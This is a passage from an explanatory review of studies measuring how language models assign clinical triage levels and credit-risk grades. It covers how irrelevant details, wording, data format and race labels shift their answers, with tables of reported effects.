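Srirag and colleagues deleted, moved or shuffled turns in the simulated conversations to find out which parts the models relied on. The table gives the range of changes in QWK across the six models.

| Change to the conversation | Effect after first instalment | Effect after whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the opening complaint | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
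| Move the complaint to the end | Same text as deletion | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Shuffle the turns | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Delete a stretch of later turns | 0.00 to +0.02 (text unchanged) | −0.02 to +0.01 |

In the last row, the first instalment was identical with and without the later turns, yet GPT-5.5's score still changed by up to 0.02, so differences of that size are within the noise.

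Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that they settle on an answer at the start and fail to revise it. The results after the first instalment fit this explanation, but they would fit almost any other, because a model that has read only a few turns has to rely on the complaint.

The results after the whole conversation fit less well with the idea that the first thing a model reads fixes its answer. If that were so, putting the complaint last should have caused a lasting loss, but neither moving it to the end nor shuffling the turns caused a clear loss in any of the six models. Deleting the complaint caused a statistically clear loss in only three.

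A better explanation may be that the opening and the rest of the conversation each support roughly the same answer, so having both doesn't help the models. When the models guessed the complaint from the later turns alone, their guesses were fairly close in meaning to the recorded complaint, with an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The later turns also contained other evidence that should have helped. In those turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs for level 1 patients, compared with 1.8 for level 5 patients. The models could therefore find relevant facts but did not use them to make better decisions. Srirag and colleagues call this a failure to integrate evidence, and their data support that explanation better than they support anchoring.

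They also calculated how much probability the four open models gave to the reference level, using a measure called surprisal:

$$S=-\ln p(y_{\text{true}})$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each of the five levels an equal chance would score $\ln 5$, or 1.61. All four models started above 2.2, and their scores then rose by between 0.74 and 1.82, which means the typical probability they gave the reference level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

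Surprisal can rise because more evidence pushes a model away from the right answer, but it also rises when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer it has already chosen. Growing overconfidence probably explains much of Gemma-4-31B's result, because its surprisal increased the most while its QWK barely changed.

### Too many patients in levels 2 and 3

All six models placed patients mainly in levels 2 and 3 in both sets of conversations. They under-triaged level 1 patients and rated many level 4 and 5 patients as too urgent. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, April 2025) had already reported that models tended to avoid assigning level 1 to patients from the same hospital database.

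This habit would lower accuracy only slightly in an ordinary emergency department. Nurses in the Northern California study put 79% of patients in levels 2 and 3, and only 0.6% in level 1. A model could miss every level 1 patient there and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Srirag and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of cases at each level, so the same habit lowered scores much more in their test.

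Their prompt may also have pushed patients into level 2. It told the models to follow the rules exactly, to assign level 2 for severe pain, and to move a level 3 patient up if any vital sign crossed its limit. In the ESI handbook, severe pain and abnormal vital signs are only reasons to consider level 2. A model that followed the prompt would therefore rate the woman with abdominal pain from the opening example one level too urgent.

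### Why scores are higher on cases with stated thresholds

These results are far below the 97.2% accuracy that Chun and Elkins reported for their five-level triage case. That case differs from the realistic ones in its reference label, input and task, and there is some evidence about how each difference affects accuracy.

Faulty reference labels are probably not the main reason. Lee and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, now an old model, with three sets of cases:

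| Cases | Source of the reference level | QWK | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice cases from the ESI handbook | Handbook | 0.923 | 78.7% |
| Korean hospital records | Three experts, in hindsight | 0.599 | 52.0% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED records | One nurse | 0.562 | 56.8% |

Nurses' mistakes are probably not the main problem, because the score was only slightly higher on the Korean records, which experts had relabelled, and exact accuracy was lower. This comparison is rough because the Korean hospitals use a different five-level scale. The large difference is between the handbook and the hospitals. Handbook cases give fuller descriptions and have clear answers, and GPT-4o may have seen them in training because the handbook is public.

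The form of the input affects accuracy even when the reference level stays the same. In the test by Srirag and colleagues, each record and its simulated conversation had the same reference level, but QWK was 0.17 to 0.36 lower after the whole conversation than on the record. Part of the drop could occur because a conversation may leave out facts that are in the record. For example, ten rounds of the EHR2Dial-Triage conversations covered 86% of the patient facts that Zhu and colleagues classed as important for triage.

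The strongest evidence about the task itself comes from telephone triage, where a nurse chooses among outcomes that range from calling an ambulance to home care. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 566 short cases with 14 possible outcomes. When the model chose the outcome directly, it was right 47% of the time and too cautious 44% of the time. Accuracy rose to 95% when the model instead selected one of 314 written guidelines and answered that guideline's yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule set the outcome from the most urgent question answered "yes".

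This comparison favours the second method because the case writers built each case to test one guideline question. The guidelines therefore defined the right answer, and the model did not have them when it chose directly. On 50 of the cases, the guideline system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. These scores show that a model can apply detailed written rules very well, but not that it can judge a patient better than a nurse.

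Giving a model the ESI rules is not enough to get the same benefit. Srirag and colleagues included the rules in every prompt, and the best score on complete records was still 0.701, probably because the ESI, unlike Chun and Elkins's rules, leaves the hardest questions to judgement.

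## Which irrelevant details have changed triage decisions in experiments?

Researchers have changed models' medical advice by adding a friend's reassurance, a sentence about the patient's neighbourhood, or a few blank spaces. Most of these experiments used fewer than five triage levels, and some of the added details were not truly irrelevant. The most direct evidence on triage comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026.

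### Reassurance from family and friends

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 patient scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added data such as vital signs and test results.

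The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions combined four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, a barrier to care such as having no insurance, and a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels for each vignette. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes (clear cases) and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half (borderline cases). The table shows the results for the clear cases.

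| Correct level | Accuracy | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The errors clustered at the two extremes, much as they did when other models assigned ESI levels. The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes about two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested the service on four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and it recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers.

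The researchers measured the effect of the added details in borderline cases by counting how often an answer differed from the baseline answer for the same vignette. The baseline patient was a man with no stated race, no barrier to care and no friends reassuring him.

| Detail | Answers changed without it | Answers changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Family or friends play down the symptoms | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
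| Barrier to care | 17 of 240 (7.1%) | 23 of 240 (9.6%) |
| Patient is a woman | 18 of 240 (7.5%) | 22 of 240 (9.2%) |
| Patient is Black | 23 of 240 (9.6%) | 17 of 240 (7.1%) |

Only the remark had a statistically significant effect. The 240 answers without it include the 30 baseline answers, which cannot differ from the baseline. Excluding them raises the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 3.8%, which barely affects the comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts to measure how often answers change by chance, but the 3.8% is a rough estimate, since those prompts differ from the baseline only in race, gender or access to care.

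### Why the odds ratio is 11.7 and not 4.5

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for the remark, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The counts in the table give a much smaller figure:

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232}\approx 4.5$$

Both figures are correct. The 4.5 compares all the answers with the remark to all the answers without it, while the 11.7 estimates the remark's effect within a single case. The 11.7 comes from a mixed-effects model, which, like the cumulative-odds model described earlier, includes a term for differences between cases.

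When answers change much more readily in some cases than in others, pooling the cases moves the odds ratio towards 1. Suppose all 40 changed answers came from six of the 30 borderline vignettes. Each vignette has eight answers with the remark and eight without, so these six would have 32 changes in 48 answers with the remark and 8 in 48 without. Their odds ratio would be (32/16)/(8/40) = 10. The other 24 vignettes would add 192 unchanged answers to each group, which lowers the pooled odds ratio to 4.5.

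Neither number means that the remark made a change 11.7 times as likely. The rate of changed answers rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%.

### Which way the answers moved

Of the 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent than the baseline and 19 were more urgent. The reassuring remark accompanied 32 of the 40, so at least 11 of those 32 must have become more urgent, even though a reassuring remark should make advice less urgent if it has any effect. Even the most uneven split these totals allow, 21 less urgent to 11 more urgent, would not be significant on a sign test (p ≈ 0.11).

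The remark therefore made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the advice less urgent overall. A tester who measured only net drift would have found almost nothing, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the near-zero drift that Chun and Elkins found when they added emotional stories. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log, and GPT-5 Mini was one of the models that showed no clear drift in Chun and Elkins's tests.

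Differences between the prompts could also matter. Chun and Elkins labelled their stories and told models to ignore inadmissible information. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the remark before the symptoms and asked the service to base its answer only on the information in the message, which included the remark.

Accuracy would not have revealed the effect either, because the physicians accepted two levels for each borderline case and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than both. But for most of these cases, the two accepted levels were going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is a large difference to a patient.

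In the clear cases, the remark did not significantly change the under-triage rate among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours (17.9% without it, 13.4% with it). Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a friend's opinion has little effect when the clinical signs are strong. That fits the threshold model described earlier, in which a small influence changes only cases near a cutoff. But their test covered 14 vignettes and counted only under-triage, so it would have missed any answers that became too urgent.

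The results for race, gender and access are weak evidence that these details have no effect. In clear cases, the odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out a clinically important disparity. Their prompts also never described a patient as white, so the test compared patients labelled Black with patients whose race was not stated.

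In one case, about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across seven such scenarios, however, the researchers found no consistent pattern. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes, and in one scenario it appeared more often with the results than without them.

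### Did the answer format cause the failures?

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse Today reported. In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued that the missed emergencies came from the answer format, which forced the service to pick a single letter and discouraged it from asking questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues have since narrowed that claim. Their revised paper (2026) is titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, where the earlier title had "not model capability".

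The original argument relied mainly on an asthma case written for it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed similar gaps. Two Claude models chose emergency care every time in both formats.

For the revised version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 baseline vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, and the pattern reversed.

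| Format | Accuracy on all vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models missed more emergencies when they answered in free text. However, the scorers had rated every reply counted as a miss as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", and many of these replies advised the patient to be seen the same day, or to go to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high. The four-level scale has no category for such advice. The physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

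The emergency error rate therefore depends heavily on the format and on one disputed label. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, so they could not show what caused its failures.

Their criticism applies much less to the finding about relatives' remarks. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same format with and without the remark, so the format alone cannot explain why more answers changed when the remark was included. The format could still have made the effect look larger or smaller. When a model must answer with a letter, a slight change in judgement becomes a different triage level, while a free-text reply might change only in emphasis. No one has yet repeated the borderline comparison with free-text answers.

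The larger replication left out the remarks, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran a smaller test with all 16 versions of two emergency vignettes, using the original prompts and two models. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency department.

| Model and case (symptoms only) | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
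| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), although it concerns one patient and one model. It is more worrying than anything the remark did to ChatGPT Health, because all the changes were towards less urgent care for a patient with a life-threatening condition. The physicians had classed this case as clear, but it was evidently still close to the model's cutoff. A hospital therefore cannot assume that distractors will affect only the cases its staff find difficult.

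### Thirty-two social details and the ESI

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to triage 220 visits from a public sample of hospital records. The study covered all five ESI levels. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, race, main complaint, vital signs and pain score. Zhang then added a sentence at the start about one of 32 topics, including insurance, transport, neighbourhood income and time of arrival.

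Each topic had a positive and a negative form. For example, the patient either "has comprehensive private insurance coverage" or is uninsured and delays care because of the cost. Zhang compared the average level under each form with the average when no sentence was added.

The positive and negative forms led to significantly different average levels for 24 of the 32 topics, far more than the one or two expected by chance. These shifts occurred even though the prompt told the model to use only standard ESI principles.

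Other topics moved the triage level in the same direction whichever form Zhang used. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. That is possible, but the baseline prompt had no extra sentence, so adding any sentence might have shifted the level. Zhang could have tested this by adding neutral filler of the same length.

In some cases, both the positive and negative forms of a sentence also contain clinical clues. In the positive form of the sentence about distance, the patient lives nearby and "arrived within 10 minutes of symptom onset", which suggests a sudden illness. In the negative form, the patient faced long travel delays, which suggests that treatment is overdue. A nurse might reasonably treat either as a reason for concern.

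Zhang used ChatGPT to draft the sentences and removed clinical information from some of them, but a good deal remained. For example, a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may have a complication, and fear of a violent partner can be relevant to how an injury happened and whether the patient is safe. Sentences about the neighbourhood's average income or whether the buses were running are much better distractors. Zhang doesn't separate these groups and shows the size of each topic's shift only in charts, so the 24 topics with significant shifts can't be counted as 24 cases of bias.

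GPT-4o mini rated patients as more urgent when an added sentence mentioned an ambulance. In the hospital data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same recorded triage level, so the model could favour white patients without using race. The added sentence also mentioned a delay in finding transport, so the ambulance may not explain the whole increase in urgency.

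This single-author paper from Palo Alto High School tested one small, old model. Its design is useful because comparing opposite forms of the same detail can reveal effects that adding a single sentence would not. The results need repeating on current models, with neutral sentences and with clinicians checking the wording.

### Tone, typos and blank spaces

A patient's writing style can change a model's triage advice even when the facts stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered cancer patients' questions and Reddit health posts in nine ways. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, for advice on each message. They classified the replies on three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such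 as a test.

Unlike most researchers in this area, they measured a noise floor and subtracted it from the rate of changed answers. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for five of the nine alterations.

| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Receive a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
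| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Colourful language had the largest effect. Gourabathina and colleagues had Llama-3-8B rewrite the messages in a more dramatic style, which can make symptoms sound worse or less credible, so this is a less clear test of irrelevant detail. They changed the spaces and capitals with simple text-editing rules that left every word in place, and the effects of those changes are smaller but much harder to justify.

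On the question about managing at home, changes toward less care exceeded the noise floor by an average of 4.6 points. MIT News reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, but the paper's 7-point average counts answers that changed in either direction.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though the models wrongly reduced care more often, so the alterations must also have corrected some answers. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed both effects. On the question about visiting a clinician, most of the alterations led the models to wrongly reduce care more often for women than for men.

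The models are now old. Llama-3-8B also classified the replies, so some of the apparent changes could be classification errors. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same kinds of changes to patient messages did not affect human clinicians' accuracy.

### Race, housing and sexuality

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. They ran each case once without a social label and once with each of 23 labels, such as Black, unhoused, transgender or high-income. The models decided whether the case was urgent, which tests and treatment the patient should get, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

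The effects on urgency were small. Together, the nine models rated Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients urgent about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the same patients without a label. Sax and colleagues found the opposite among nurses, who more often gave Black patients too low a priority. When Omar and colleagues analysed the models separately, only two showed significant differences in urgency.

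The same labels had much larger effects on mental health advice. GPT-4o's score for recommending an assessment was 0.84 higher for patients labelled unhoused than for the unlabelled versions, a rise of 84 percentage points if each step from "no" to "yes" counts as one point. A test of urgency alone would have greatly understated the label's effect.

The published version of the study is larger, with 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others.

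Whether these labels are irrelevant depends on the decision. A doctor discharging a patient needs to know whether they have housing. Housing could also be one reason among several to offer a mental health assessment. But housing is not one of the ESI's criteria for urgency. Sexual orientation alone is no reason to assess the mental health of someone who came in with a broken wrist.

### Stray facts and confident suggestions

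Two studies of medical exam questions help show what makes a distractor effective. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant sentence to each question in a standard set. Some sentences used a medical word in another sense, such as the star sign Cancer. Others mentioned a bystander's illness, such as an aunt's friend with low blood sugar. The medical term always came from one of the question's wrong answers.

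These sentences reduced accuracy by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4% on average, and general open models lost nearly 11%. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, so the instruction that Chun and Elkins used may not help with every kind of distractor.

The exam format probably made the problem worse. In one question, the patient joked that a novel had a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA", and GPT-4o called this a hint and chose the single-stranded DNA virus. Looking for hints makes sense in an exam, because exam writers seldom include a sentence for no reason, but it works poorly for hospital notes, which often contain stray remarks.

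RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a University of Toronto study that compared distractors with outright suggestions. The researchers gave ten models 400 radiology exam questions, half with images, and then added a misleading fact, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a confident statement in the style of an expert.

| Prompt | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and image |
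|---|---|---|
| Original question | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Hint to prefer the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Confident expert-style statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On text questions, the misleading fact lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the expert-style statement by about 21. Nicholas Dietrich, the study's lead author, suggests that models may find irrelevant details easier to discount, while training may lead them to treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. But on image questions, the misleading fact was almost as harmful as the other two additions. All three image scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that the added text pushed the models towards particular wrong answers.

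The text results are consistent with the idea that a statement suggesting an answer is more dangerous than a detail that only adds noise. If so, it would be more important to test triage with a senior colleague's "this looks like a level 4" than with an unrelated family story. No experiment here has compared the two directly on the ESI.

### Effects by type of detail

In the table, changes in rates and accuracy are in percentage points unless marked with a percent sign.

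| Detail | Outcome scale | Model | Effect | Truly irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family or friends play down symptoms, borderline cases | Four triage levels | ChatGPT Health | Changed answers rose from 3.3% to 13.3%; odds ratio 11.7 within a case, 4.5 pooled | Mostly; it is an opinion, though a friend may have seen how ill the patient looks |
| The same remark, one ketoacidosis case | Four triage levels | Claude Opus 4.6 | Emergency advice fell from 8 of 8 to 1 of 8 | Yes; the symptoms still called for emergency care |
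| Race, gender or barrier to care, borderline cases | Four triage levels | ChatGPT Health | No significant effect; differences of −2.5 to +2.5 | Largely, for urgency |
| 32 social details | Five ESI levels | GPT-4o mini | Positive and negative forms differed for about 24 | Mixed; several contain clinical evidence |
| Colourful language | Manage at home, yes or no | Four models, including GPT-4 | 12.9 more changed answers than the noise floor | Uncertain; rewriting may alter how severe symptoms sound |
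| Extra spaces or all capitals | Manage at home, yes or no | Same four models | 5.4 to 6.4 more changed answers than the noise floor | Yes |
| Race, housing or gender identity labels | Urgent or not urgent | Nine models | Urgent ratings rose by 1.5 to 1.8 for the affected groups | Mostly, for urgency; housing matters for discharge |
| Medical word used in another sense, or a bystander's illness | Multiple-choice exam | Commercial and open models | Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9% | Yes |
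| Misleading fact | Radiology exam, text only | Ten models | Accuracy fell by 4.4 | Intended to be |
| Confident expert-style statement | Radiology exam, text only | Same ten models | Accuracy fell by 21.1 | No; expert opinion is normally evidence, but here it was wrong |

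## How do models grade credit risk, and what moves their grades?

A lender can ask a language model to apply the lender's tier rules to an applicant's figures, which takes only simple arithmetic. It can also ask the model to predict from the applicant's record whether they will repay, and no stated rule gives that answer. Models make mistakes at both tasks, and researchers have altered the models' answers by rewording the question, changing the layout of the data and stating the applicant's race.

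### Applying stated rules

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year towards debts and has missed no payments. The prompt included these rules:

| Risk level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | Debt-to-income ratio below 30% and no missed payments |
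| Medium | Ratio between 30% and 50%, or one missed payment |
| High | Ratio above 50%, or two or more missed payments |

This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the only correct answer is Medium. The rules do overlap for some other people. For example, a ratio of 55% with one missed payment fits both Medium and High.

The researchers worded the question in five ways and ran each version 100 times at temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0.

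| Wording | Instruction | What the reply could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the ratio, then classify | Level only |
| 2 | Classify, then explain why | Level, then reasons |
| 3 | Classify, and review the ratio | Level only |
| 4 | Classify, calculate the ratio, classify | Level only |
| 5 | Give the ratio and the level | Ratio, then level |

The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and every wrong answer was High. Garcia-Lorite and Merino plot the shares for each wording and temperature but don't give the numbers. Asking the model to review or clarify its answer did not fix the errors and sometimes made them more frequent.

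In some replies to wording 2, the model began with "High risk", calculated that the ratio was 40%, and then corrected the level to Medium. All the replies to wording 2 were right if we count the final answer, but a lender whose software read only the first line would have recorded some wrong tiers.

These replies suggest that the model chose a level before it did the division. That may be why a reminder to review the ratio did not help, since wordings 3 and 4 gave the model no room to write out its working. But stating the decision first can't be the whole explanation, because Chun and Elkins also made models do this, and their loan applicant got the correct tier 100% of the time.

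A lower temperature would not necessarily help either. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives High a probability of 70% and Medium 30%. Medium's probability would be 26% at a temperature of 0.8, 34% at 1.3 and 40% at 2.0. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, but if the more probable tier is wrong, the model will also be wrong more often.

A ratio of 40% is halfway between the two cutoffs, so this should have been the clearest Medium case. The experiment shows that a good result with one wording doesn't guarantee a good result with another, but it covers only one borrower and one small model, so it can't establish how common such errors are.

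### Predicting who will default

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with LightGBM, a standard program that learns from tables of data by combining many decision trees. The comparison used about 396,000 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. LightGBM learned from 80% of the loans and their outcomes. The language models got no examples (a "zero-shot" test) and estimated each borrower's probability of repaying from 21 facts.

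The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen repaid loan gets a better score than a randomly chosen defaulted one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 |
| LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B combined | 0.70 |

The language models did better than guessing but worse than LightGBM, and combining Gemma with LightGBM did worse than LightGBM alone. LightGBM had the advantage of learning from about 317,000 past loans, records that a new lender would not have. The result gives lenders that do have such records a good reason to use them. Larger and newer language models might narrow the gap.

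The 21 facts included the grade from A to G that LendingClub had already given the loan, and a finer sub-grade from A1 to G5. AlMarri and colleagues used 250 of the loans to estimate how much each fact influenced the predictions. The letter grade was the most influential fact for Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The models were therefore partly repeating LendingClub's own assessment, and their scores don't show how well they could have assigned the grade themselves. The models also nearly ignored the length of the loan, which was the third most influential fact for LightGBM.

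A model's account of its own reasoning was not always reliable. Gemma's explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios sometimes raised its estimate of the chance of repayment.

### The same data in a different layout

A loan record is usually a row in a table, and someone has to turn it into text before a language model can read it. In *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025), the researchers wrote the same loan records in several formats, including the three shown here for an invented applicant:

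| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| JSON, a common data format | {age: 45, sex: male, months: 24, purpose: car} |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, months is 24, purpose is car |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old man wants to borrow money over 24 months to buy a car. |

Ten open models were tested on records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. When the records were formatted as JSON, none beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method trained on the same kind of records. Most did no better than a program that gave every applicant the same answer. Two models trained on financial text had no clear advantage.

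Changing the format altered the models' accuracy and the gap between their treatment of men and women, but no format was best everywhere. Plain sentences in the LIFT style worked best for one large Llama model on the Ghanaian data, but that advantage did not carry over to the other models and countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether any format beat logistic regression. A chart caption lists a few modest successes, but according to the conclusion, every model did worse than logistic regression when it had no examples to learn from.

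Random variation between runs can't explain the differences between formats, because Azime and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers instead of sampling replies. But each test set had only about 120 to 290 applicants, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The LIFT version also changed more than the layout, since it corrected spelling mistakes in the column names.

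Including a few solved examples in the prompt raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.9% to 59.6%, but did not reliably make the decisions fairer. With eight examples, the approval rates of creditworthy men and women in the Ghanaian data differed by more than 10 percentage points in some formats.

Some models showed no gap between men and women, but that doesn't mean they judged applicants well. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.00 on both fairness measures in all three countries, the same as programs that approved or refused everyone, and models in this study often gave nearly everyone the same answer. A fairness score therefore needs an accuracy score beside it, for the same reason that a distractor test needs evidence controls.

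These fairness measures also compare different people. A gap between men and women could come from real differences in their records, so it doesn't prove that the word "female" changed any decision. Testing for that effect requires submitting the same application with only the label changed.

### Scales with more grades

Companies receive credit ratings on longer scales. *CreditXAI* (2025) describes a system of several language-model agents that rates companies on eight levels from AAA to C. The system chose the correct level 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best single agent.

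*CreditARF* (2025) uses a language model to extract information from a company's annual report. A separately trained classifier then combines this information with financial figures to predict the rating. The language model never assigns the rating itself, but anything it extracts can still influence the result.

These tests measure accuracy, not the effect of irrelevant details. The best evidence of such details moving a credit decision along an ordered scale comes from a mortgage-pricing experiment in which models had to choose among 15 interest rates.

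### Race and mortgage decisions

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers inserted a score of 640, 715 or 790. They also labelled each applicant as Black or white, which produced six versions of every application. They asked the models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

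OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical finances. It also gave them interest rates 0.35 points higher on average. That rate difference is about the same as moving seven in ten Black applicants up one step on the 15-step interest rate scale.

To make these gaps easier to interpret, Bowen and colleagues converted them into points of credit score:

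$$\text{score equivalent}=\frac{\text{effect of the race label}}{\text{effect of one point of credit score}}$$

For GPT-4 Turbo, an extra 61 points of credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, or about 0.07 per point. Labelling an applicant as Black lowered approvals by 8.5 percentage points, about the same effect as cutting a white applicant's score by 120 points.

The researchers repeated the experiment with seven other models. On average, Black applicants would have needed scores about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher for the same interest rate. These figures are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded estimates. The table shows how much the models differed.

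| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Score equivalent | Interest-rate gap (percentage points) | Score equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 | 75 | 0.19 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | 47 | 0.24 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (approved everyone) | – | 0.07 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.3 (not significant) | 31 | 0.24 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 | 67 | 0.47 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 | 37 | 0.37 | 26 |
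| GPT-4 | −0.3 (not significant) | −2 | 0.09 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.5 | 121 | 0.35 | 31 |

Credit-score points are a useful unit of drift because lenders already understand them and because they put approvals and interest rates on the same scale. On the CFPB's five-tier scale, for example, the prime tier runs from 660 to 719. A 52-point penalty would push prime applicants with scores up to 711 below 660, while a 22-point penalty would push down only those with scores up to 681.

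The score equivalent can mislead because it is a ratio, which becomes large when credit scores have little effect on a model's decisions. Claude 3 Sonnet approved 97% of applicants and had an approval gap of only 1.1 percentage points, but its score equivalent is larger than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), which had a gap of 31.9 points. The 52-point average mixes both kinds of result. The interest-rate figure is more dependable because credit scores clearly affected the rates all eight models set, and all eight gave Black applicants significantly higher rates.

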